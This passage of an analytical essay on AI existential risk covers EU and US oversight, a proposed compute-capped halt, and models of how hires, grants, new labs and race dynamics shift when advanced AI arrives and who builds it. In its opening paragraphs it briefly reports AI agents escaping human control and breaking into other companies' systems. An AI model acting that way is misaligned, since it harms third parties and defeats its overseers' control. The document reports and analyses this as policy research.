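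Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Whether the Act covers such incidents matters well beyond these two cases, because an AI system could cause a catastrophe before it goes on sale.

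Even when companies are clearly required to report incidents, regulators can learn only about those that somebody has noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said AI companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

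In the United States, the states were the first to regulate AI safety. Illinois's SB 315 requires published safety frameworks and, from 2028, audits. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. If advanced AI arrives before 2028, the Illinois audits will come too late. The federal government has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Congress could still challenge the state laws.

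The main federal safety measure, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for seeing that problems get fixed. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump called these standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

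The Accord could raise c if the auditors are competent and the boards listen to them. It does little for s, because none of its four steps gives an auditor or an official the power to stop a launch. The signatories did accept that turning the steps into law later might make sense, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

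The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the bill covers internal use, it avoids the uncertainty over research in the EU's Act. But someone would have to recognise the danger as imminent, and an AI system that escaped human control might give little warning.

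Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was still rewriting it in late November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that her version adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan also wants stricter state laws to remain in force. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

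### Does oversight lower the risk?

The evidence here shows only that governments can get companies to write fuller safety frameworks, report incidents and suspend a product. Advanced AI does not exist yet, so nobody can compare how often it causes a catastrophe with and without regulators.

It is much harder to know whether governments would recognise a fault that could cause an existential catastrophe. The incident reports reached the EU only after the agents had broken into other companies' systems. Aviation regulators learned from one crash after another, but regulators of advanced AI may have to get the decisive case right the first time. Better evidence would be a case where outside testers found a dangerous fault the company had missed, and the system stayed off the market until the company fixed it. Even that wouldn't show how well the same testers would do against a system more capable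 than they are.

This uncertainty is a reason to give oversight a modest effect in the comparison, but not to leave it out.

### A halt: oversight and delay in one policy

Most oversight aims to make advanced AI safer without delaying it much, but the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would do so by delaying it, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and their paper explains how governments could enforce the kind of ban he and Soares want.

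The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern the agreement through a joint council, which other powerful states could later join. The limits use FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations in a training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model freely.

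The upper limit is strict enough that nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, although people could go on using existing ones. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act would subject developers to supervision only from 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

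Governments would check compliance by tracking the specialised chips used to train AI. Large training runs need thousands of these chips, and few companies supply them, so inspectors could trace existing stocks through sales records, electricity use and intelligence work, and follow new chips from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Better algorithms could make a small training run as powerful as a large one, so the coalition would also ban some research on algorithms and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations.

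These controls address much of the overhang argument, because they would limit how much hardware and how many new methods accumulate. But if the agreement collapsed after ten years, developers could still combine the hardware and methods that had built up.

Whether a long halt lowers the risk depends on r, the rate of safety progress. With a transition risk of 20 per cent and a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a twenty-year halt raises the chance of survival from 80 to about 85 per cent if r is 2 per cent a year. If r is zero, the chance falls to about 78 per cent. The halt improves the odds if r is above roughly 0.4 per cent a year, which is a low threshold. But the halt could itself lower r, because some safety work requires studying stronger systems.

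The same halt looks much worse for people alive now. If safe advanced AI would have prevented the deaths that occur during a twenty-year delay, the delay is about as bad for them as a 15-percentage-point increase in extinction risk, which is three times the gain in the favourable case.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and open some paths to authoritarian rule. They think racing to superintelligence would be more dangerous in all the ways that matter most, including the concentration of power. Their judgement on power is open to doubt, because a council of two governments that tracked the world's AI chips would itself hold a great deal of power, and either government might try to keep a secret project going.

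They also accept that the political will does not exist. The United States and China have begun a dialogue on advanced AI, covering testing practices and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither measure limits what anyone can build. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

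Some American politicians want the United States to pause advanced AI development without waiting for other countries. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would impose a pause until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

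## What one action changes: the date and the leader

Most people can affect AI development only by taking a job, giving money or starting a company, since few can order a halt or write a law that binds every developer. Each job, donation or company helps some developers more than others. To judge such an action, people need to estimate how much it changes the date advanced AI is built (Δt) and the chance that the more cautious developer builds it first (Δq).

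### How the two effects are linked

Suppose an action makes a careful company ten days faster and its only rival does not react. Without the action, the company would be equally likely to reach advanced AI at any point from six months before the rival to six months after, which gives it an even chance of being first.

Advanced AI arrives sooner only if the careful company gets there first, which happens about half the time, so Δt averages five days. The leader changes only if the company would otherwise have lost by less than ten days. Ten days out of a 365-day range gives a Δq of 2.7 percentage points. If the action makes the company δ days faster, its chance of arriving first is q, and the range of possible gaps is W days wide, then

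Δt = q × δ and Δq = δ / W.

Both effects grow in proportion to δ, so their ratio does not depend on the size of the action. If one engineer can't noticeably speed up AI, then that engineer also can't noticeably change which company wins by making their own company faster. Safety research can still do good by lowering the company's own transition risk P.

In a closer race, the same help is more likely to change who wins. If neither company could be more than six weeks ahead, a ten-day speedup would raise the careful company's chance of arriving first by about 12 percentage points, and Δt would still be five days. But a winner less than six weeks ahead has little time to do anything its rival would not have done, so the developer gap D is probably smaller.

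Help for one company also helps its rivals if they can copy the results. If the rival gains half the speedup this way, the increase in the careful company's chance of winning (Δq) falls from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4, and advanced AI arrives 7.5 days sooner instead of 5 (Δt). If the rival gains all of it, advanced AI arrives ten days sooner and the careful company's chance of winning does not improve.

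### One researcher

80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that makes AI more capable, and 11 replied. It chose well-informed people it knew to disagree with one another, so the number on each side means little. Several replies still help with estimating Δt.

One respondent noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. By that count, one more researcher enlarges the field by 1/6,000. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, someone who works in the field for five years brings advanced AI forward by 5/6,000 of a year, or about seven hours. The respondent thought a safety-minded researcher could do good that far outweighs this speedup by learning from other parts of the field and influencing its norms. They did not apply the argument to large labs or funders.

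Individuals differ widely from this average. Another respondent described AI talent as extremely concentrated, with top researchers and engineers each responsible for a large amount of the total progress. If one of them does the work of a hundred average authors, the seven hours become about a month.

Many of the 6,000 authors also do nothing that brings advanced AI closer. A respondent who worried mainly about bottlenecks, such as the cost of training large models, thought most academic research didn't address them. If only 600 of the authors worked on bottlenecks, joining them for five years would bring advanced AI forward by three days. A person's role therefore matters as much as the number of people doing the work. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models speeds up AI the most and building applications much less, although good products bring in money for the next model. One survey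 respondent was especially wary of senior jobs in fundraising and publicity, which can speed up a whole company and teach few skills useful for safety.

80,000 Hours considers "someone else would do it anyway" a common but weak argument for taking such a job. Companies usually offer a job to the person they expect to do it best, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent. There is also a common-sense moral objection to doing harmful work even if someone else would have done it.

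The effect of taking the job depends on what the runner-up for the job does instead. Suppose a careful company and its rival each have 2,000 researchers and are racing as in the first example. A new researcher joins the careful company for five years, and the runner-up would have done 80 per cent as much work there.

| If the researcher takes the job | Careful company faster by | Rival faster by | Δt | Δq, in percentage points |
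|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was no runner-up, so the post would have stayed empty | 22 hours | 0 | 11 hours | +0.25 |
| The runner-up leaves AI | 4 hours | 0 | 2 hours | +0.05 |
| The runner-up fills an empty post at the rival | 4 hours | 18 hours | 11 hours | −0.15 |

In the last row, the researcher speeds up AI as much as if there had been no runner-up, and makes the careful company less likely to win. Someone choosing a job rarely knows where the runner-up will go, and 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to affect the decision much.

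### How much of an early gain lasts

A breakthrough that puts AI a year ahead today may bring advanced AI forward by much less than a year. One estimate, from a 2023 forum debate, is half a year. Chip production, investment and the training of new researchers all take time, and a breakthrough speeds them up less than it speeds up the technology, so progress after the breakthrough is slower than it would have been. This estimate would halve any Δt from early work.

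The slower progress comes later, when safety researchers have better systems to study. If a year near the end is twice as useful to them as a year now, losing one year now and regaining half a year later leaves them no worse off. The commenter who made the estimate still thought faster progress had probably been harmful since around 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3.

A respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey doubted that work near the end can replace earlier work. They imagined a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it. If a catastrophe comes five years after AGI is invented, researchers can solve only half the problem in between. The other half takes ten years of work before AGI, and each year of acceleration removes one of those years. The trade in the forum estimate works only if the useful period near the end gets longer.

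A large advance in AI may not slow the progress that follows it. People who had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies found no sign of such a slowdown, though they called this work very preliminary and had not published it. Another objection in the same debate was that AI might have developed along a different path. Large general-purpose language models became the main approach after GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed how well they worked. If researchers could easily have settled on smaller, more specialised systems instead, GPT-2 and GPT-3 did more than speed up something that would have happened anyway.

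### The money and rivals that success attracts

A visible success can speed up AI by drawing in investors and competitors. The obvious example is OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Two participants in another forum debate tried to estimate its Δt.

One participant put the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment, an increase of 2 to 5 per cent on a yearly total of $200 billion to $500 billion. If progress were proportional to investment, one year's increase of that size would save between 7 and 18 days. The other participant expected one such year to save less than a week, and the release as a whole to save between one and four weeks. The first participant estimated 8 to 16 weeks for the whole release, reasoning that the new money was more likely than most AI investment to go towards AGI, and that ChatGPT might have set off a much fiercer race between Google and Microsoft.

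The two ranges don't overlap, even though both participants were discussing the same well-known event and roughly agreed on the amount of money. A company considering a launch has to make the same estimate without knowing how the public will react. It also has to estimate when a rival would have released something similar, since only the time until then counts towards Δt.

Safety research can attract money too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. 80,000 Hours says RLHF is useful for controlling models but has arguably also sped up the field. Critics say it made ChatGPT good enough to sell, while defenders think ordinary training on well-written conversations would have worked about as well. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020.

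How a company shares its work also affects Δt. One respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey, who believed that nobody had a plan to stop AGI destroying the world, objected most strongly to publishing advances, releasing models openly and making AI companies look profitable. They advised working for a company that keeps its research private and doesn't push the frontier, which corresponds to a small δ and little leakage in the formulas above.

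### How close the rivals are

Estimating Δq requires a value for W, the range of possible gaps between companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

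For the choice of developer, the time a different company took to overtake the leader is a better measure than the number of times the top model changed. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times and described this as a sign of much fiercer competition. But that figure comes from Epoch AI's count of models, which includes the times a company overtook itself. On Epoch AI's scores for publicly released models, for example, four OpenAI models in a row held first place from December 2025 to June 2026. The table shows how long another company took to overtake each of four recent leaders, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

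| Leading model | Release date | First public model from another company to beat it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro | 15 weeks |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 weeks |

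Some of these leads may not be real. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. At OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, 0.3 points is about a week of progress. Artificial Analysis (2026), which weights a different set of tests, put Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of every other company's best model that month. Release dates can also mislead, because companies use systems internally before they sell them. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners were using its Mythos system to find software flaws before the public release.

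Companies further behind are also fairly close. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports wider gaps on some skills, including six to seven months for cyberattacks and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

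If advanced AI follows the same pattern, the first company to build it will have a rival within weeks or months, and within about half a year anyone with enough chips will be able to run something similar. A careful leader could still use a 15-week lead well, since that is nearly as long as the burst of safety work that removed almost a third of the risk in Bostrom's scenario. A three-week lead would be far too short. The pattern could break if the first system sped up its owner's research so much that nobody caught up, or if a government took control.

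For an action taken years before advanced AI is built, W should be wider than today's gaps between companies, because a company that is now far behind could be leading by then. Estimates based on how close the race is now therefore overstate how much a single hire or grant today will change who wins.

When several companies develop advanced AI at about the same time, how they treat one another may matter more than which is first. One respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey held this view and thought a job advancing AI at a large company was probably worthwhile if it improved relations between the leading companies. Their example of a large enough improvement was a 1 per cent reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it after getting advanced AI first. They thought a 0.1 per cent reduction might be too small and a 10 per cent reduction would be more than enough.

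The same respondent thought that giving an employer an insight that brought AGI forward by six months would probably do more harm than good. They did not count this heavily against taking the job, since an employee could keep such an insight to themselves. That may be hard for someone whose job is to have such insights. Nobody can measure one company's private trust in another to within 1 per cent, so an employee could easily believe they had improved it when they hadn't. The respondent advised people who could not judge their effect on these relationships to stay out of capabilities research.

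### A grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tried to influence a leading developer from inside by recommending a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the partnership.

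Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two companies that best combined an explicit aim of building transformative AI with leading research and top staff. Working with one of them could increase safety research there, make such research more respectable elsewhere and help Open Philanthropy understand the field. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within twenty years. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister and lived with Amodei and Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy.

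The published case for the grant contains no estimate of how much it would speed up AI. Open Philanthropy planned to review whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities, whether OpenAI was still a leader and whether the two still agreed about the risks, but none of these questions concerned Δt. The $30 million was about 3 per cent of the billion dollars that OpenAI reportedly had behind it, so the omission would matter little if the money were the grant's only effect. But public support from a funder known for its concern about AI could also encourage other people to work at OpenAI.

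Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, criticised the grant and the company within weeks. He argued that DeepMind had been far enough in the lead to stop and check its work, and that a close competitor made it more dangerous by giving it a reason to hurry. He also argued that OpenAI's policy of publishing its results would help others join the race. Open Philanthropy, he noted, had spent more on this board seat than on its recent grants to four safety organisations combined.

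Commenters on his post replied that the race had always involved more than two companies, since Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had AI research groups before OpenAI existed. One commenter thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had done far more to start a race, especially in Asia.

They were right about how many groups there were, but OpenAI became a frequent leader rather than just one more competitor. Five of its models alone led Epoch AI's index for 665 of the roughly 1,200 days between March 2023 and the end of June 2026. DeepMind did lose its comfortable lead, as Hoffman feared. No one knows whether it would have kept that lead without OpenAI and used it to be careful.

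The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023), said Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was quite likely the best it had made. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI pay more attention to alignment and that the money itself had hardly sped up AI. He thought staff who joined OpenAI because they cared about the long-term future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, a much larger effect, but he did not think most of them were there because of the grant.

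Greenblatt acknowledged that his figure was higher than other people's, and it is much higher than the estimate of seven hours per researcher implies. At that rate, a hundred researchers would bring advanced AI forward by about a month. Even a six-month speedup would require either that each did six times as much as an average conference author or that there were several hundred of them.

Another commenter in that discussion, Nick Laing, argued that even a 0.001 per cent contribution to speeding up the race could outweigh the benefits. Greenblatt answered that a race 0.001 per cent faster would do little harm compared with the benefit of an OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, though he thought the real speedup was much larger. Laing leaned towards thinking the trade would be harmful at a speedup of 0.1 per cent, but he was very unsure. To settle the argument, they needed to know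 how much a 5 per cent greater focus on alignment would lower P, and neither had a way to estimate it.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview quoted in the discussion. He agreed that faster AI leaves less time to prepare. But he guessed that without OpenAI, another company would have done similar things with less interest in the risks. He also said the grant was largely about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions.

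### What became of the influence

Influence over a company helps only if it lasts until advanced AI arrives. Suppose a board member lowers OpenAI's P by one percentage point, but each year there is a 20 per cent chance that something wipes out the improvement. After nine years, the expected reduction is 0.8^9, or about 0.13 percentage points.

OpenAI's later history suggests that the chance of losing influence is not small. In November 2023, the non-profit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. 80,000 Hours recounts that employees threatened to leave and Altman seemed willing to take them to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, where the non-profit's mission would not bind them. Altman returned, and the board's membership changed. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the staff could prevent them from using it effectively by leaving together.

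Safety work inside the company was fragile too. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to align superintelligence. One commenter under Remmelt's post thought this alone had justified the grant. Another noted that the computing power used for training was growing about fourfold a year, so the promised amount would be a tiny share of the total by 2027. In spring 2024, several senior members of the team left, complaining of a lack of support. The team had reportedly not received the promised computing power, and OpenAI dissolved it.

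From 2024 into 2025, OpenAI also tried to end the non-profit's direct control of the business. In October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, which is allowed to weigh a social mission against profit. The non-profit kept a minority stake and the right to appoint the board. Open Philanthropy had chosen a non-profit partner whose leaders seemed to share its values, but within nine years the board, the leadership's priorities and the legal structure had all come into dispute.

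The grant may still have succeeded. Without the partnership, OpenAI might have started safety research later or done less of it, and some of that work may have helped other companies. But a funder who counts a board seat as a lasting reduction in P should have a reason to expect the board will still be in charge when it matters.

### A new company: Anthropic

Seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly because of differences over safety. Amodei, who in 2017 was one of Open Philanthropy's two advisers at OpenAI, became Anthropic's chief executive. Safety-minded people had hoped to steer one leading company, and now they also had their own company competing with it.

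For a new company, Δq is its whole chance of arriving first, provided that it is the most cautious and would not otherwise exist. That chance looks substantial in the 2026 figures above. But the founders' departure can also raise the risk from the company they left. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic has a 30 per cent chance of arriving first and its P is two percentage points lower than that of the companies it displaces. Its existence then lowers the risk by 0.6 points. If OpenAI has a 40 per cent chance of arriving first and losing the founders raised its P by one point, the risk rises by 0.4 points. The net reduction is 0.2 points, before counting any effect on the date. Comparing Anthropic only with today's OpenAI leaves out the effect of the founders' departure on OpenAI.

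Some of the strongest evidence that Anthropic made the field safer is that, within about a year of its publishing a scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. Getting rivals to copy a safety practice can lower P whoever wins, but it is doubtful how much these frameworks lowered it, since all three companies have weakened their promises, including Anthropic in 2026.

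Critics say Anthropic sped up AI development. In a 2023 forum exchange, one guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Few companies were near the frontier then, so one more competitor could add real pressure on the others to hurry. The critic also expected any careful company to oppose rules that would slow it down much, because it has to keep its investors and staff.

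The other participant replied that releasing a product months earlier does not bring advanced AI forward by the same number of months. Research would have continued without the release, investors might have responded just as strongly to GPT-4, and governments would have started paying attention later. They had taken the danger of acceleration more seriously in mid-2022, before ChatGPT drew so many others into the race. The same company can therefore change the date of advanced AI a lot when it starts and much less once the field is crowded.

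The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also had to judge Anthropic before he joined it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he accepts that the company makes the race worse and shortens the time available. He still expects it to do more good than harm, because leading companies can do useful things that others can't, such as setting good standards for testing and sharing credible evidence of danger, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure than he would like to be, and he worries that the company already employs too many of the people who work on safety.

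Carlsmith gives no figure for Δt, and his judgement could reverse depending on its size. Suppose the transition risk is 20 per cent and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. If safety progress is 10 per cent a year, about five weeks of acceleration would cancel the invented gain of 0.2 percentage points. If safety progress is 1 per cent a year, cancelling the gain would take about 20 months of acceleration. If the critic's guess of three to five months is right, Anthropic's founding would be harmful in the first case and beneficial in the second.

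## When backing a developer speeds up the race

The estimates for a single hire, grant or new company mostly assumed that rivals wouldn't change their behaviour. But a company that sees a competitor gaining on it may rush or do less safety work, as one critic thinks OpenAI did because of Anthropic. Supporting a careful company can therefore change the transition risk P at every company, as well as the chance that the careful one builds advanced AI first.

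Let ΔP be the change in P that the rivals' reaction causes, whichever company wins. The total change in existential risk is then roughly

ΔP − D × Δq.

A reaction that raised P everywhere from 20 to 20.02 per cent would cancel the 0.02-point gain in the earlier example. Nobody could detect a change that small, so economists and philosophers have used models of races to work out at least which way the reaction goes.

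### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that many later ones draw on. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners when µ is small.

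A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others pick.

Suppose µ and e are both 1 and neither of two teams knows how capable either team is. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and winning instead of losing is worth s to it. But half the time it would have won anyway, and the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. The gain of 0.01 × s equals the expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 when s is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With n teams, s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A third team would therefore lower s to a third and raise the risk to 67 per cent.

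Now suppose both teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. The weaker team can score at most 0.6, by dropping every precaution, so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The weaker team would have to cut its own level to 0.3 to catch up, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of success. Letting the leader win gives a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth half as much to the weaker team, which is equally good, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, again up to a maximum of 1.

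The table shows the average risk of disaster from these formulas when µ is 1.

| | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. Extra teams nearly always add danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. When µ, the importance of skill, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only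 weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The effect of supporting a team depends heavily on its position in the race. In the example with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and full enmity, raising the leader's capability by 0.1 cuts the risk from 70 to 60 per cent. Giving the same help to the weaker team raises the risk from 70 to 80 per cent. Founding a third team with a capability of 0.8 raises it to 90 per cent, while a third team at 0.5 would leave it at 70.

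These results depend on every team having the same preferences, so none is careful by nature. A newcomer that insisted on complete safety would score zero or less and lose. In the model, a team also gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety. Karnofsky believes some useful precautions are fairly basic, and if they also take little time and effort, a careful company could keep them without falling far behind.

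### Does another competitor make the race more dangerous?

In the working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find that splitting the same total resources among more firms raises both speed and risk. Each firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety.

When enough firms compete, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI carries a 30 per cent chance of doom whoever builds it, success is worth 100 to the winner, and doom is a loss of 300 for every firm. The expected value of building AGI is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, while that of letting a rival build it is −0.3 × 300 = −90. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public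 policy school where she works, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

The effect of money on risk also reverses at this point, where reaching AGI stops being worthwhile in itself. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also lowers the risk once AGI arrives if there are few firms, because they can afford more safety as well as more speed, but it raises that risk if there are many. A donor to a careful company therefore needs to know how many firms are competing, and the real number at which the effect reverses is unknown.

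Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors also find that adding a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. It would be one more competitor, but a government could design it to put safety ahead of speed, and private firms might become more careful in response. The case for founding a careful private company is similar, but such a company has to satisfy investors, so its caution is less secure.

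*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of an extra competitor by modelling the period between AI that can automate software engineering for AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both assumptions come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other rows are calculated from the model.

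| Companies | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule on pace | 69 months | 6% |

The increase happens because a company that slows down alone gives up some of its chance at the commercial prize and removes much less danger than if all the companies slowed together. With three equal companies, for example, each produces only a third of the danger. A fourth company makes both problems worse, but a fifth has no further effect, because four companies already put as much computing power into research as the model allows. This fits the earlier suggestion that Anthropic affected the race more when few companies were near the frontier.

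The advantage of being first matters about as much as the number of companies. If a head start improved a company's chance of the prize only half as much, three companies would take 29.4 months and run a 49 per cent risk, slightly lower than the risk with two companies in the main case. Gan also assumes that companies set their research effort at the start and never change it. In the main case, an extra company adds no risk if the pace stays the same. When Gan drops this assumption, each company may race less hard, but the total risk still rises as the number of companies grows to five.

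Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reached the opposite result about extra competitors. It assumes that every company ends up with a product, that looser restrictions make a product stronger, and that a catastrophe occurs if the least restricted product crosses an unknown threshold. One company alone is fairly careful, and two are the most reckless. Beyond two, recklessness falls because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins.

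That result requires the gain from winning to be small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. In Polborn's formula, going from two companies to five weakens the incentive to loosen restrictions by about a third if the gain is a tenth of the loss, but strengthens it by more than a quarter if the gain is ten times the loss. An extra company probably also adds more danger than his model allows, because he assumes it adds no separate chance of an accident, while real AI companies use different systems and make different mistakes. Both he and Gan find that going from one company to two is harmful, which is the step Hoffman accused OpenAI of causing in 2017.

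Another of Polborn's results counts even more strongly against backing a careful company. In his model, all companies end up with the same restrictions, which depend only on the preferences of the most reckless one. If a rival is already running a greater risk, being stricter makes a careful company less likely to win without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions too. D is then zero, even though the companies have different preferences. The result is weaker if each company can cause a separate accident, because a company's own caution then still prevents some accidents.

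Some competition may even slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies can rush to release AI when being first gives them an advantage, and are more likely to do so when their technologies are similar. But companies can also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments rather than their own.

### Do rivals copy caution?

Supporters of a careful company hope that its rivals will slow down when it does. UChicago Harris reports that Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety. A company is unlikely to convince them if it can revise its promise when they move ahead.

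Gan finds that when one company holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Let the prize be worth Z times what each company would keep even if it lost. If N companies are level and one holds back slightly, the others slow down only if Z is greater than N(N − 2). With two companies, the rival always slows down. With three, Z must be above 3, and with four, above 8. Below those values, the rivals speed up.

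This is because extra speed changes the odds most when they are close to even. If one of three equal companies drops back, each of the others goes from a one-in-three chance of winning towards one in two, so speed becomes more valuable to both. But a company that is more likely to win also has more to lose in a catastrophe. A larger prize strengthens this second effect. In Gan's main case, Z is exactly 3, so slight restraint by one company doesn't change the others' speed. If one company slows all the way to the pace of the common rule, the others slow too, but only part of the way to that pace.

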